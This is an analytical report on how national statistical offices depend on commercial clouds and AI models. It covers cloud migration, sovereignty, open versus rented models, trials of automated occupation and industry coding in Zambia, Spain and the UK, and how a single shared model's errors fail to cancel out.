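No statistical office is known to have completed, or even timed, a move of its production from one cloud provider to another. The closest evidence is Statistics Norway's migration from its old systems to Dapla. By the end of 2025 it had moved 119 statistics, was working on another 140, and had not started on 83 statistics and related products.

Progress was slower than planned. *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), from the office's independent advisory council, Rådet for Statistisk sentralbyrå, gives the original target for that date as 168. Statistics Norway told the council that it had set the target early and on uncertain grounds. Several complex statistics remain, and the council is still asking for a clear plan of the expected benefits.

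To keep the migration on pace, Statistics Norway also postponed other development work and stopped publishing its monthly national accounts, which track the economy between the quarterly figures. In the annual quality review, its divisions report better code and more automation, but also missing tools, less time for analysis and too much reliance on the few people who have mastered the new technology. An exit budget that counted only the provider's fees and the engineers' hours would miss most of these effects.

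Statistics Norway has to rebuild every production process from scratch in this migration, but programs already written in R and Python could largely stay as they are in a later move between clouds. It has also hired its own developers instead of relying on consultants, so more of the knowledge needed for a move is in-house. These are good reasons to expect a later move to be easier, but they don't establish whether it would take three months or three years.

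The office could begin to answer that with a rehearsal, copying the files for one moderately complex statistic to a second provider, rebuilding the access rules and producing a past quarter's figures there. It would record the hours spent and compare the results with the published figures. Repeating the exercise with a harder statistic would show how far the first result generalises. The recorded hours would give Thindberg's medium rating a measured basis.

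The time matters because some threats give more warning than others. A price rise or a court ruling may leave months to prepare, and a portable platform is well suited to that. A forced suspension might leave no time. The office would then need an up-to-date copy of its data elsewhere and a place to run its programs, and Thindberg mentions neither. The low rating for forced suspension means that Statistics Norway thinks it unlikely, but only a rehearsal without access to Google would show how long the office could keep publishing if it happened.

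## The case for public infrastructure and open models

An office with a good exit plan still depends on its supplier until it leaves. Some statisticians and researchers want official statistics to run on systems that a public body can inspect, freeze at a known version and keep running, whatever a supplier or a foreign government decides. The two arguments for this are national sovereignty and the need to repeat a calculation years later.

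### Statistical sovereignty

An essay on the website Bot Populi, prepared for a 2024 conference of IBGE, the Brazilian statistical office, sets out the sovereignty argument in full. It argues that a people can govern itself only if it knows its own territory, economy and society, and that citizens need independent figures to judge their government. States met both needs by concentrating statistics in public offices. The essay concludes that "there is no national sovereignty without statistical sovereignty", because a country that no longer controls how it produces its figures loses part of its self-government.

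The authors see a threat in the growing role of Microsoft and Google. They write that both firms lobby at the UN Statistical Commission and that the firms' foundations finance the partnership behind the UN Global Platform, a project for sharing data, methods and technology between statistical offices and companies. The platform has hubs at statistical offices in Indonesia, Rwanda, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil. The authors fear that poorer countries will supply data and receive finished methods from abroad. They want these countries to adapt new technology and build their own skills. They also recommend that offices review agreements involving large technology firms.

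The essay summarises its authors' research without setting out the evidence. A hub inside a public statistical office could just as well strengthen local skills. It is also unclear how far the argument extends, since even a server in the office's own basement contains foreign chips, and hardly any country could make every part of its systems itself. The argument is more convincing if it means that the office should choose its own methods, which the UN's Principle 2 already requires.

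### What it takes to rerun a model

The practical argument is easier to apply. Suppose an office discovers in 2031 that its 2026 instructions to a coding model contained a mistake, much as ONS discovered its occupation-coding fault in 2022. The office wants to correct the instructions and recode the old answers, changing nothing else.

With an open model, the office can do this if it has kept the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and the software that runs them. It also needs the old instructions, the list of categories and the settings, including one that makes the model always choose its most likely answer. The rerun should reproduce the old codes almost exactly, though a different chip can round numbers differently and occasionally change a close decision. With a rented model, the supplier keeps the weights. If it has retired that version, the office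 still has its old codes but can't separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of switching models.

Ponsen, Puts and Toepoel (2025) point out in *How to cope with innovation and the pace of change* that people disagree about what makes a language model open source. A developer might publish the weights but not the training data or procedure. An office that has only the weights can freeze the model and test it as often as it likes, but it can't trace a wrong code back to the training text that caused it.

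Freezing a model also preserves its faults. It helps comparisons over time because the same answer gets the same code each year, but the trend can still be wrong, as the earlier manufacturing example showed. The office will eventually have to update the model anyway to handle new kinds of job and new official lists.

### Open models on Dutch servers

Statistics Netherlands began investigating language models in September 2023. That December, the Dutch government took the preliminary position that public bodies should not, in principle, use services such as ChatGPT without a contract, because such services generally could not show that they complied with privacy and copyright law. The position did not exclude models that an office could download and run itself. Statistics Netherlands therefore limited its research to these models and ran them offline on its own cluster of graphics processors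 (GPUs), the chips that most AI models need.

Ponsen and colleagues give data security as the main advantage of this arrangement, and list poor insight into how commercial models were trained among the drawbacks of renting. They don't argue from reproducibility, but the arrangement also lets the office rerun its models, provided it keeps the old versions.

The most advanced uses so far are a chat assistant for all staff and a programming assistant for developers. In early 2024 neither was fit for the whole organisation, because of problems with hardware and managing the software. After testing the chat assistant with 50 users and the programming assistant with 20, the office decided to go ahead. The project team advised it to buy new, expandable hardware. Users had not found the assistants much worse than the commercial products they knew.

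Statistics Netherlands has also experimented with assigning industry codes to descriptions in its business register, but as of the November 2025 paper, none of its text-classification work had reached production. The Dutch case shows that a well-equipped office can run open models securely, but not yet how accurate the resulting statistics would be.

### A small classifier in Spain

Statistics Spain uses a cheaper method in CodIA, its tool for assigning descriptions of economic activities to the 664 classes of the new Spanish list of industries. CodIA uses fastText, a small open-source program written by Facebook researchers. FastText represents each word as a short row of numbers, averages the rows for the whole description and calculates a score for every class. Unlike a language model, it largely ignores word order.

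Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* why the office chose fastText. The office was short of computing power, had a deadline, and needed something robust enough to maintain. The French office had experience with fastText and advised them. Barragán and colleagues also suspected that a more sophisticated model would gain little from descriptions that are mostly one to ten words long. They considered a language model without special training far less accurate than the best methods, and thought using one would raise confidentiality problems. A language model combined with a search, or fine-tuned on the task, would probably have been more accurate than fastText, but would have needed much more work and computing power.

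The team first trained CodIA on about 420,000 examples, some of them from a special survey of 110,000 businesses. On about 1,000 descriptions that experts had checked, it chose the right class 63% of the time, and it did especially badly on rare industries. The team then added the official descriptions of each class, replaced words with synonyms and used commercial-style language models, accessed online, to generate more business descriptions. This enlarged the training set to about 2.5 million examples. The larger training set and word representations already trained on Spanish raised accuracy to 69%. When the team added difficult queries from the public to the test, the new version was right 53% of the time, compared with 41% for the version trained only on real data.

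CodIA went into production in January 2025. Training it takes less than ten minutes on a laptop, so the office can easily keep old versions and make new ones. CodIA can also suggest several codes for a person to choose from. At its most permissive setting, it suggests eight codes on average, and the right one is among them about 85% of the time.

An accuracy of 69% means about three in ten descriptions end up in the wrong class, though some of those errors disappear when the office combines classes into broader industries. It is unclear how much accuracy Spain gave up, because Barragán and colleagues compare the advantages and drawbacks of each family of models but don't score them on the same records. The office can run CodIA without a language model, but the training data now includes descriptions generated by one of what businesses such as bakeries and consultancies do.

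### Onyxia and the European project

The French contribution is a shared way of working centred on the Onyxia portal. *Onyxia* (Comte, Degorre and Lesur, 2023) reports that the portal's developers designed it to avoid cloud providers' proprietary products. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has built a proof of concept with similar aims, described in Mészáros's *Cloud agnostic datalab*. But Statistics Norway runs Onyxia on Google's cloud, so using public software doesn't by itself put the infrastructure under public control.

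In the AIML4OS project, offices share both software and computing facilities. According to INSEE's *One-Stop-Shop For Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning for Official Statistics AIML4OS*, the French office is responsible for coordinating a common AI laboratory, which opened through the SSP Cloud, a platform built on Onyxia (AIML4OS, 2025). ODowd (2025), in *The AI/ML One-Stop-Shop*, counts 16 participating countries and calls the result "AI commons". Seven of the project's 13 work packages develop specific uses, including text classification. A small office could get expertise there that it could not afford alone. However, the funding runs only until March 2028, and an office that depends on the laboratory will need to know who pays for it afterwards.

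### Two US orders

Supporters of public control often point to two recent cases in which US government action cut users off from American technology.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Under the order, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address and that he moved to a Swiss provider (The Week, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor halts tribunal's work*, 2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Both statements may be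 true, since the court could have kept its services while Khan lost his email address.

The United States had sanctioned eleven people at the International Criminal Court (ICC) by the end of 2025, but not the court itself. Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) reports that the court was still using Microsoft while it moved to openDesk, an office suite from a German public company. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the sanctions had complicated the court's work but not stopped it. He expected that sanctions on the whole court, which Trump had reportedly considered, would stop its work.

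The second case concerned AI models directly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest and most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had acted over a minor method of bypassing the model's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

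No statistical office is known to have lost a production system. The models had been on the market for only three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. But a 19-day interruption would take up almost half of the six weeks ONS has between the end of a survey period and publication.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique but stops more harmless programming requests than before. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Job descriptions are unlikely to trigger a filter for cyberattacks, and Anthropic notifies users when a request is blocked. Still, an office that recorded only "Fable 5" could not tell from that name which filter was in place or whether Fable had answered. Storing a copy of an open model prevents this kind of change.

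### Norway's reply

Thindberg replies that neither case generalises to a whole cloud platform, because the sanctions applied to named individuals and the export controls to two AI models. The reply is correct about what happened. A statistical office is also a far less likely target than a court that has ordered the arrest of an American ally.

For models, though, Thindberg's own account supports the other side. Norway was on a list of countries that the United States had authorised to use its AI, and the June order overrode the list. Thindberg concludes that an order can withdraw a US-operated service from all its foreign users, wherever their data are stored. The two cases are therefore a better argument for keeping a copy of the model than for leaving the commercial cloud. An office can do either without the other, as shown in the table, which assumes that the office keeps copies of its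 data and any open model outside the cloud.

| Arrangement | If an order withdraws the model | If the cloud provider fails | Rerunning old codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model, commercial cloud | Coding stops | All production stops | Only while the supplier offers that version |
| Rented model, own servers | Coding stops | Coding may stop if the model runs on that cloud | Only while the supplier offers that version |
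| Open model, commercial cloud | Coding continues | All production stops until the office moves | Possible |
| Open model, own servers | Coding continues | Production continues | Possible |

Running an open model on a commercial cloud gives an office most of the protection that the June case shows it needs, and costs much less than building a new data centre.

### Outages and late releases

No official figures are known to have come out late because of a commercial cloud, and the documented disruptions had other causes. If commercial clouds were a serious danger to continuity, some such delays should have occurred by now. This is weak evidence of safety, however, because an office need not publish the technical cause of a delay.

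Rosstat, the Russian statistical office, postponed its October 2026 inflation figure from 13 to 25 November after cyberattacks, according to Interfax's *Инфляция в РФ в октябре составила 0,99%* (2026). Rosstat said it had found no leak of protected data. Interfax (2026) had reported earlier that month that Rosstat was keeping parts of its infrastructure isolated while it checked them, and had given respondents more time to submit data.

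A government that moves its systems to its own infrastructure still creates a shared dependence if it puts them all in one building. In September 2025, a fire at a data centre run by the South Korean government disrupted 39 systems of the national statistical office, which finished restoring them a month later (The Asia Business Daily, *National Data Agency Fully Restores All Systems Disrupted by NIRS Fire*). The day after the fire, the office's websites were down, but it still expected to publish industrial and price figures on schedule (The Asia Business Daily, 2025). The centre housed 647 government systems (Lee, 2025, *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*).

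Ageing systems can also stop a release. New Zealand's social development ministry failed to publish months of benefit and housing figures because its ageing analysis platform had broken down and needed manual repairs, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Months of benefit, housing data not published by MSD*. The ministry had the data but could not complete its pre-publication checks. Public ownership does not protect systems from attack, fire or neglect, though these cases are too few to establish whether public systems fail more often than commercial ones.

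### The price of control

Staff may cost more than machines. In 2003 an Italian ministerial directive encouraged public bodies to adopt open-source software, and Istat, the Italian statistical office, later wrote several statistical packages in the open language R. About two decades after the directive, some of its production units still used SAS, a commercial product. In an account published alongside Statistics Netherlands' *Building a FOSS ecosystem for statistical data processing*, Istat attributes this to an ageing workforce trained in SAS, a shortage of people to manage the change and managers' fear of disrupting publication. Maintenance of some of Istat's own packages suffered when their developers retired. Istat planned an official support network for R from 2025. A language model would require similar support from people who are harder to recruit.

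Hardware matters most for large models. Coding a year of Zambia's survey with a rented model would cost a tiny fraction of the price of a server that could run a large open model. Spain avoided this expense by using fastText on a laptop, but fastText needed hundreds of thousands of coded examples. A small office may not have the server or the examples. It could rent computing power for an open model and keep its own copy of the weights. It could then rerun old codes, but it would still depend on a cloud provider.

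Security is another weakness for small offices. Statistics Netherlands reduced the risk by disconnecting its models from the internet, but someone still has to install updates by hand and control access inside the building. An office that can't keep up with those tasks may expose more data on its own servers than it would on Google's.

The loss of accuracy from using an open model is harder to estimate. When Ponsen and colleagues chose their models in December 2023, commercial products led the general rankings and the best open model was seventh. Six months later, that model had dropped 90 places. The team warned that such rankings are hard to interpret and that commercial models might not do much better on the office's own tasks. An office can measure the difference by running an open and a commercial model on the same expert-coded answers. If the two score about the same, the open model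 is the better choice because the office can freeze it.

### Open models can be shared too

Statistical offices that work in public tend to share what they make, and sharing is one purpose of AIML4OS. In *One-Stop-Shop for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, Kay (2024) expects reusing solutions to cut costs and improve quality across the EU. The statistical offices of Iceland, Denmark, Italy and Brazil have already adopted Dutch data-cleaning packages.

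Sharing a model carries a risk that sharing ordinary software does not, because nobody can find mistakes by reading a model's weights as they can by reading code. Statistics Netherlands credits outside users with making its packages more robust, since anyone can read the code and report a mistake. Offices that download the same model share its mistakes, just as offices that rent the same model do.

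Spain and France share less than this. Both have used fastText, but each office trains its program on its own country's records, so a shared method need not produce the same mistakes. Both have also used language models to prepare training data. If they used the same model, some of its errors could have entered both systems, which are otherwise under national control.

Offices also have less choice among open models than it appears, because several of the leading ones come from a few Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Statistics Netherlands picked the highest-scoring open models that its hardware could run, which is a sensible rule for one office. If every office with similar hardware followed it, many would end up with the same model. Choosing a different firm's model would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. No government can withdraw a copy that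 an office has already stored, but the office still relies on the firm that developed the model to publish the next version.

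## The case for a common AI model: accuracy and comparability

Statistical offices that code answers by hand make many mistakes, and these differ from country to country. A good model might code more answers correctly than people do, and if every country used it, their figures might be easier to compare, although the offices would all share the model's mistakes.

### How consistently people code

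The International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) sorts jobs into ten major groups, shown by the first digit of a code, and divides these into smaller groups, with 436 at the four-digit level. Many offices keep an index for their coders that lists job titles with a code for each. Tijdens and Kaandorp (2018), in *Validating occupational coding indexes for use in multicountry surveys*, compared 20 of these indexes, 18 of them in languages other than English. They translated the titles into English and found 5,350 that occurred more than once. Only 64% of these had the same four-digit code each time. Agreement rose to 70% at three digits, 74% at two and 80% at one, so the indexes disagreed about even the major group for one title in five.

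These figures probably overstate the disagreement. The 5,350 titles came from 19,044 entries, or three to four per title, and one index with a different code was presumably enough to make a title inconsistent. Tijdens and Kaandorp relied on online dictionaries and Google Translate, which may have given two different jobs the same English name. A title can also refer to different work in different countries, in which case different codes are correct.

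Coders also introduce errors. The first round of SHARE, a survey of people aged 50 and over, covered eleven European countries and Israel in 2004 and 2005. Each country's team hired and trained its own coders, and the countries shared only part of their coding guidelines. In *Measuring and Detecting Errors in Occupational Coding* (2016), Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues recoded 2,790 Dutch answers with a coding program, CASCOT, and an expert coded the answers for which the program's result was uncertain. Even at the first digit of the occupation code, the new codes differed from SHARE's for 28% of people's last jobs and 30% of their current ones.

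Belloni and colleagues count every difference between SHARE's codes and the new ones as an error by SHARE's coders, although some of the new codes must be wrong too. They also propose equations that predict a coding error from the characteristics of the person and the job. If such equations work, human errors are not purely random.

### The Zambian test

In Zambia's Labour Force Survey, interviewers assign occupation and industry codes themselves in the field. The codebooks run to 433 pages for occupations and 306 for industries, and assigning a single code can take up to ten minutes. Interviewers can search an electronic version by keyword, but a spelling mistake may lead them to the wrong code.

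To see whether language models could do better, Rossow and colleagues obtained 1,059 randomly chosen records from the 2023 survey. Officials who oversee the survey at the national level coded them independently of the enumerators, and the researchers treated the officials' codes as correct. They discarded 48 records with incomplete or invalid codes and set aside 11 as worked examples for the models, which left 1,000 for the test.

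For each record, the language model received the shortlist of about 20 codes from the search stage, the official description of each code, the 11 worked examples, and the person's job title, duties and employer's main activity. The shortlist contained the right code for 90.6% of occupations and 88.1% of industries, so even a perfect language model could have scored only about 90%.

The seven models assigned the correct four-digit code to 60–63% of occupations and 57–66% of industries, compared with about 51% and 48% for the enumerators. The table shows each model's gain over the enumerators in percentage points and its cost in US dollars.

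| Model | Gain on occupation | Gain on industry | Cost per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.5 | 9.1 | $137.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.2 | 15.7 | $49.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.8 | 12.2 | $21.90 |
| GPT-5 | 10.9 | 15.8 | $21.69 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.2 | 17.1 | $3.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.4 | 9.0 | $1.88 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.9 | 13.8 | $1.07 |

Paying more did not buy better codes. GPT-4 Turbo cost 128 times as much as GPT-5 Nano and was less accurate on both tasks.

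The savings in staff time could matter as much as the accuracy. Rossow and colleagues estimate that enumerators would save 130 working days a year and headquarters staff another 43. Interviewing for the 2023 survey ended in December 2023, but the annual report did not appear until November 2024. A cheap model could also produce figures that Zambia doesn't have. Coding the jobs in its 2022 census by hand has been too much work, but GPT-5 Nano could code them for about $4,250.

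The result depended heavily on how the researchers set up the models. In an earlier trial, Rossow (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo beat the enumerators at most levels of detail. But *Artificial intelligence in national statistics*, an International Growth Centre blog post, shows that the model was 21 points worse than the enumerators on four-digit occupation codes. In that trial, it had neither the codebooks nor worked examples. In the later test, the same model had both, as well as a shortlist, and was 10.5 points better than the enumerators.

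That is a difference of more than 30 points, whereas the best and worst of the seven models differ by only 2.4 points on occupation. Two offices that both rent GPT-4 Turbo could therefore produce very different codes.

### Recoding 7,701 workers

Rossow and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini recode all 7,701 employed people in the 2022 survey. The shares changed in every major occupational group and in many industries.

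| Group | Enumerators | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation: services and sales workers | 27.7% | 32.8% |
| Occupation: managers | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Occupation: armed forces | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| Industry: wholesale and retail trade | 26.3% | 28.8% |
| Industry: manufacturing | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Industry: agriculture, forestry and fishing | 25.4% | 23.7% |

The rise from 27.7% to 32.8% is in the share of people who do service and sales jobs, whichever industry employs them. It leaves out others who work in service industries, such as teachers. Rossow and colleagues cite it when they suggest that Zambia may be turning into a service economy without first industrialising. The industry codes are better evidence for that, and they show a smaller rise of about 3.3 percentage points across all service industries. These figures are shares of the sample, which covers some provinces more heavily than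 others, so national estimates would need weights.

The 5-point change in the total is the net result of movement in both directions. GPT-5 mini moved 788 people into services and sales and 395 out. Enumerators may have been counting small traders who run their own business as managers, which would explain the fall in managers. The change in the armed forces is harder to explain, because the model kept only one of the 127 people whom enumerators had put there. This suggests a systematic fault on one side, in the coding or in the handling of the data, and someone should check those records before using either figure.

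The officials had coded records from 2023, not these from 2022, so the exercise shows how much the figures depend on the coder but not which set is more accurate. The model's better score on the 1,000 test records is a reason to prefer it, but fewer mistakes need not mean more accurate shares, as in the earlier manufacturing example. The test records have codes from the enumerators, the models and the officials, so comparing the share of managers in all three sets would show whose figure was further off. Rossow and colleagues report only how many individual codes each coder got right.

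### Vague answers and doubtful expert codes

Rossow and colleagues believe that their models have reached the best possible score on these records, because many of the answers are too vague to identify a single code. "Retail sale of meat products", for instance, could describe a butcher's or a general food store, which have different industry codes. Enumerators, officials and models all chose between such codes more or less arbitrarily. The officials also made mistakes. In early tests, the researchers found cases where they preferred a model's code to the official's, based on their own knowledge of Zambia.

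The occupation scores fit this explanation, since cheap and expensive models did almost equally well. But the scores would be similar if all the models failed on the same answers for some other reason. On industry, the best model scored 8 points higher than the worst, so the choice of model still mattered even though the answers were vague.

Errors in the officials' codes also make the comparison with enumerators less certain. An enumerator hears the whole answer but often writes down only a few words of it. If the officials judged the written words alone, as the models did, some correct enumerator codes will have counted as wrong. On the other hand, officials and enumerators work for the same agency and may share habits that the models don't have. Having a second team of experts code the same records would show how often experts agree with each other, and therefore how high a score anyone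 could expect. The International Growth Centre has started a project to produce a better standard, and its *LFS automation* describes how it recruits and trains Zambian graduates to code survey answers.

Better coding cannot restore details that nobody wrote down, so some systems, including ONS's Survey Assist, ask respondents follow-up questions. *SOCbot* (2026) presents another such system, which codes job titles during the interview and asks about duties, industry or qualifications when a title is too vague. Its coding was about as reliable as that of trained human coders. Reliability here means agreement between coders, who can agree on a wrong code.

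### Models that assume a richer country

Some of the mistakes in the early Zambian tests came from a lack of local knowledge. When a person sold chicken, models often placed the job in a fast-food chain, although in Zambia such a person more likely sells on the street. One model also had difficulty coding a seller of fried cassava, a staple root vegetable. Most models miscoded a brewer of *kachasu*. Coding this person correctly requires knowing that kachasu is distilled, which puts it in a different industry from beer, and that it is illegal, so shops and markets are unlikely to sell it.

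Rossow and colleagues trace these mistakes to training text that comes mostly from North America and Europe. They turned all three cases into worked examples and added a reminder that in Zambia informal self-employment is common and many sellers work from stalls or on the street. These tests predate GPT-5, and newer models may well identify kachasu correctly. But even a model that can describe street food can still treat an answer of only "selling chicken" as restaurant work.

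This error matters more if many poorer countries adopt the same system. Street selling is common in many of them, and the same assumption would lead the system to count street vendors as restaurant workers in each one. Every country would then appear to have less informal work than it has, and comparing the countries would not reveal the error.

Zambia's researchers could correct the assumption because they had expert codes, knew the country and read through the mistakes. An office that installed the finished system would get Zambia's corrections but none for its own local drinks, crops and trades. It might also get unsuitable rules, such as a worked example in which every Zambian soldier is treated as a commissioned officer unless the respondent says otherwise. If 20 countries copied that rule, their figures for military officers would be consistent with one another but far too high.

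### Two accounts of the British results

The UK evidence is harder to interpret because there are two very different descriptions of it. In its account of the ClassifAI trial, the ONS Data Science Campus reports only a "marginal improvement" over existing methods. Its documentation for the program's code explains that ClassifAI was compared with logistic regression, an older statistical technique, and scored on its agreement with clerical coders on five-digit industry codes. Neither document gives percentages.

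A far larger gain appears in *AI zamiast ręcznej pracy. Brytyjski urząd liczy oszczędności w tysiącach godzin*, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's summary of a Financial Times report. According to Andrew Banks, a senior data specialist at ONS, a tool based on a Google language model raised the accuracy of industry coding from 71% to 80% and saved 350 hours a year on two surveys. The article doesn't name the tool, but the description fits ClassifAI or a successor.

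A rise from 71% to 80% removes almost a third of the mistakes, which few people would call marginal. The two accounts most likely describe different comparisons. The original trial tested a quickly built prototype on answers from October 2023 to March 2024, and its result covers only answers that clerks had been able to code. ONS expected further work on the search stage to improve the result. Banks may have been describing a later version, or comparing it with the method the two surveys used before. The 80% could also refer to broad industries, which are easier to assign correctly than five-digit codes. The newspaper does not report how detailed the codes were or how correctness was judged, so the two accounts are compatible, but ONS would have to publish the comparison behind the higher figures to confirm this.

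Unlike the Zambian test, neither account shows that a model codes better than people. The original trial scored a model by how often it agreed with the clerks, so a correct code counted as an error whenever the clerks had chosen a wrong one. The saving so far is also modest, at 350 hours, or about a fifth of one employee's working year.

Rzeczpospolita also writes that ONS has introduced the tool for official data. If so, the office has gone beyond trials, and a Google model already affects some British figures. The UK's statistics regulator, OSR, found mainly research and testing, but it also noted that nobody has an overall view of how much AI the British statistical system uses, so both accounts could be right.

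### What comparability requires

Suppose that two countries, A and B, publish the share of their workers who are managers. Each published figure is the true share, *p*, plus a bias from coding, *b*. The published gap between the countries is then

(p_A + b_A) − (p_B + b_B) = (p_A − p_B) + (b_A − b_B).

The first term on the right is the real difference between the countries, and the second is the difference between their coding habits. The comparability argument is that applying one set of rules everywhere makes the two biases equal, so the second term disappears and the gap between the published shares is correct, even though both shares may still be wrong.

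A general language model has an advantage here over programs such as the French and Spanish ones, which each office trains on its own country's records. Rossow and colleagues warn that a program trained on enumerators' codes may learn the enumerators' biases. A language model that works from the international codebook does not rely on one country's past codes, although it may introduce its own assumptions, as it did with the chicken seller.

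By September 2025, six government agencies and eight other organisations were using the Australian Bureau of Statistics' occupation-coding service. They reported more automatic coding and less clerical work. Because the service applies common rules, they should all get the same code for the same job description, which separate teams of clerks might not.

To produce statistics that are comparable between countries, national offices would need more than a common supplier. They would all have to use the same version of the whole system, update it together, and use the same list of categories. Belloni and colleagues note that in 2012 only about half of the 150 countries associated with the International Labour Organization used ISCO, while the rest had their own list or did not classify occupations. Britain and Australia, for example, code to national lists, and converting those codes to ISCO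 reintroduces national rules.

The answers would also have to be equally informative. If people in one country describe their work in a full sentence and enumerators in another write down two words, the model has to guess more often in the second. The model may also work better in English than in languages that are rare in its training text. Where the same job title means different work in two countries, the model has to assign different codes, or it will erase a real difference. Even if the model made mistakes at the same rate in both countries, the biases could still differ because the countries have different mixes of jobs.

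Timing also matters, because a common model can make comparisons worse while only some countries have switched to it. If a country with exactly the same workforce as the Zambian sample used GPT-5 mini while Zambia kept its enumerators, managers would make up 1.8% of workers in one country and 8.9% in the other, entirely because of the coding. Each country would also have to recode its older answers to avoid a break in its time series.

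A consistent system makes some mistakes easier to correct than thousands of separate misjudgements by enumerators, which no single rule can fix. After ONS found the fault in its occupation coding, it could announce a revision of the affected Labour Force Survey data (*The revision of miscoded occupational data in the Office for National Statistics*).

Statistical offices could achieve some of the gain in comparability without AI. The international index of job titles existed only in English when Belloni and colleagues wrote in 2016. A shared index in many languages would remove much of the disagreement that Tijdens and Kaandorp found, and staff could read and correct it line by line. It would help less with long, misspelt or unusual answers, where language models are most useful.

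The Zambian and British trials each covered one country, so they provide evidence on accuracy but not on comparability. A direct test would translate expert-coded job descriptions into several languages and run every version through the same system. The share of descriptions that received the same code in every language would show whether the system was more consistent than the national indexes. Comparing those codes with the experts' would show how often the system gave the same wrong code in every language.

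## The case against a common AI model: errors that do not cancel

Statistical offices rely on many small mistakes offsetting one another. One clerk files a shop manager under sales, another files a salesperson under managers, and over thousands of answers the totals come out roughly right. A model that misclassifies a certain kind of answer tends to do so every time, in every country that uses it. Survey researchers have studied a smaller version of this problem since the 1950s, because individual interviewers and clerks also tend to repeat their own mistakes.

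### Interviewers and clerks

Some interviewers probe a vague answer, and others write it down and move on. Answers collected by the same interviewer are therefore slightly more alike than answers collected by different interviewers. American statisticians worked out how this affects a survey. Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow published a general model in 1953, Hansen, Hurwitz and Bershad covered errors in censuses and surveys in 1961, and Kish put the theory into a simple form in 1962. *A methodological investigation of non sampling error* (Wiggins, 1990) reviews their work.

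The variance of an estimate measures how much it would vary if the office repeated the survey. With *n* unrelated answers, the variance of their average is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single answer. Now let each interviewer question *m* people, and let ρ be the correlation between two answers that the same interviewer collected. Each answer is then related to *m* − 1 others, and the variance of the average becomes

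σ²/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

*The anchoring method*, a 2022 paper on interviewer effects, gives 35 respondents per interviewer and a ρ of 0.03 as typical values. The factor in brackets is then 1 + 34 × 0.03, or about 2. An office that interviews 2,000 people therefore learns about as much as it would from 1,000 unrelated answers. The University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* calls this smaller number the effective sample size.

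The correlation depends on the question. In the 1950 US census, which had data on 705 interviewers, ρ was at most 0.005 for age and sex but reached 0.05 for difficult items, according to Kish's summary of earlier studies. Later work suggests that such figures may be somewhat high. Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, pooled nine surveys and found smaller correlations than the older literature. They also warned that estimates from a single survey with 30 to 40 interviewers are unstable. Part of the correlation may also come from differences in whom each interviewer persuades to take part, as *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?* points out. Clerks in an office receive the answers after the interviews, so these differences don't add to the correlation in their errors.

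Kalton and Stowell (1979) gave six professional coders the same answers to six survey questions. The coders disagreed a good deal, especially over general and catch-all codes. The correlation within each coder's work was usually small, but Kalton and Stowell noted that even small values can greatly reduce a survey's precision, because a coder codes far more answers than an interviewer collects.

The UK's 2000 Time Use Survey shows how large the loss can be. Respondents described in their own words what they did in every ten minutes of a day, and seven coders sorted about 21,000 of these diaries into categories, some 3,000 each. Five of the seven then coded the same 40 diaries, and Sturgis (2004), in *The Effect of Coding Error on Time Use Surveys Estimates*, compared the results. For coders the factor is

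1 + ρ(m − 1)(1 − K),

where K is how often coders agree. Coders who nearly always agree have few idiosyncrasies to pass on to the results.

These five agreed on the broad type of activity 94% of the time, which most researchers would call excellent. For hobbies and games they agreed 90% of the time, and ρ was 0.034. With 3,000 diaries per coder, this ρ was enough to multiply the variance of the hobby figures by about 11 and the margin of error by 3.4. Sturgis recommends hiring more coders so that each has a smaller workload. By the formula, using 14 coders instead of seven would have multiplied the variance by about 6 instead of 11.

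The exact factor is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the hobby correlation runs from 0.009 to 0.25 and the 40 diaries were not a random sample. Occupation coding seems to be less affected. Sturgis cites a 1997 British study by Campanelli and colleagues in which ρ was between 0 and 0.0058 and coders agreed 78% of the time.

### One coder for a whole survey

A model that codes every answer is like a single clerk who codes the whole survey. Suppose a survey has 10,000 answers, and apply Campanelli and colleagues' highest correlation for occupation and their rate of agreement. If seven clerks share the work equally, the answers give about as much information as 3,500 unrelated answers. If one clerk codes them all, that figure falls to about 730. Giving that clerk 100,000 answers raises it only to about 780, and it can never exceed 784, however many people the office interviews.

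These numbers are for human clerks, and the correlation between a model's errors could be smaller or larger. A model that makes few mistakes will do little harm even if it repeats all of them. But an office that uses one model cannot apply the remedy Sturgis recommends, because running the same model on a hundred machines is still using one coder.

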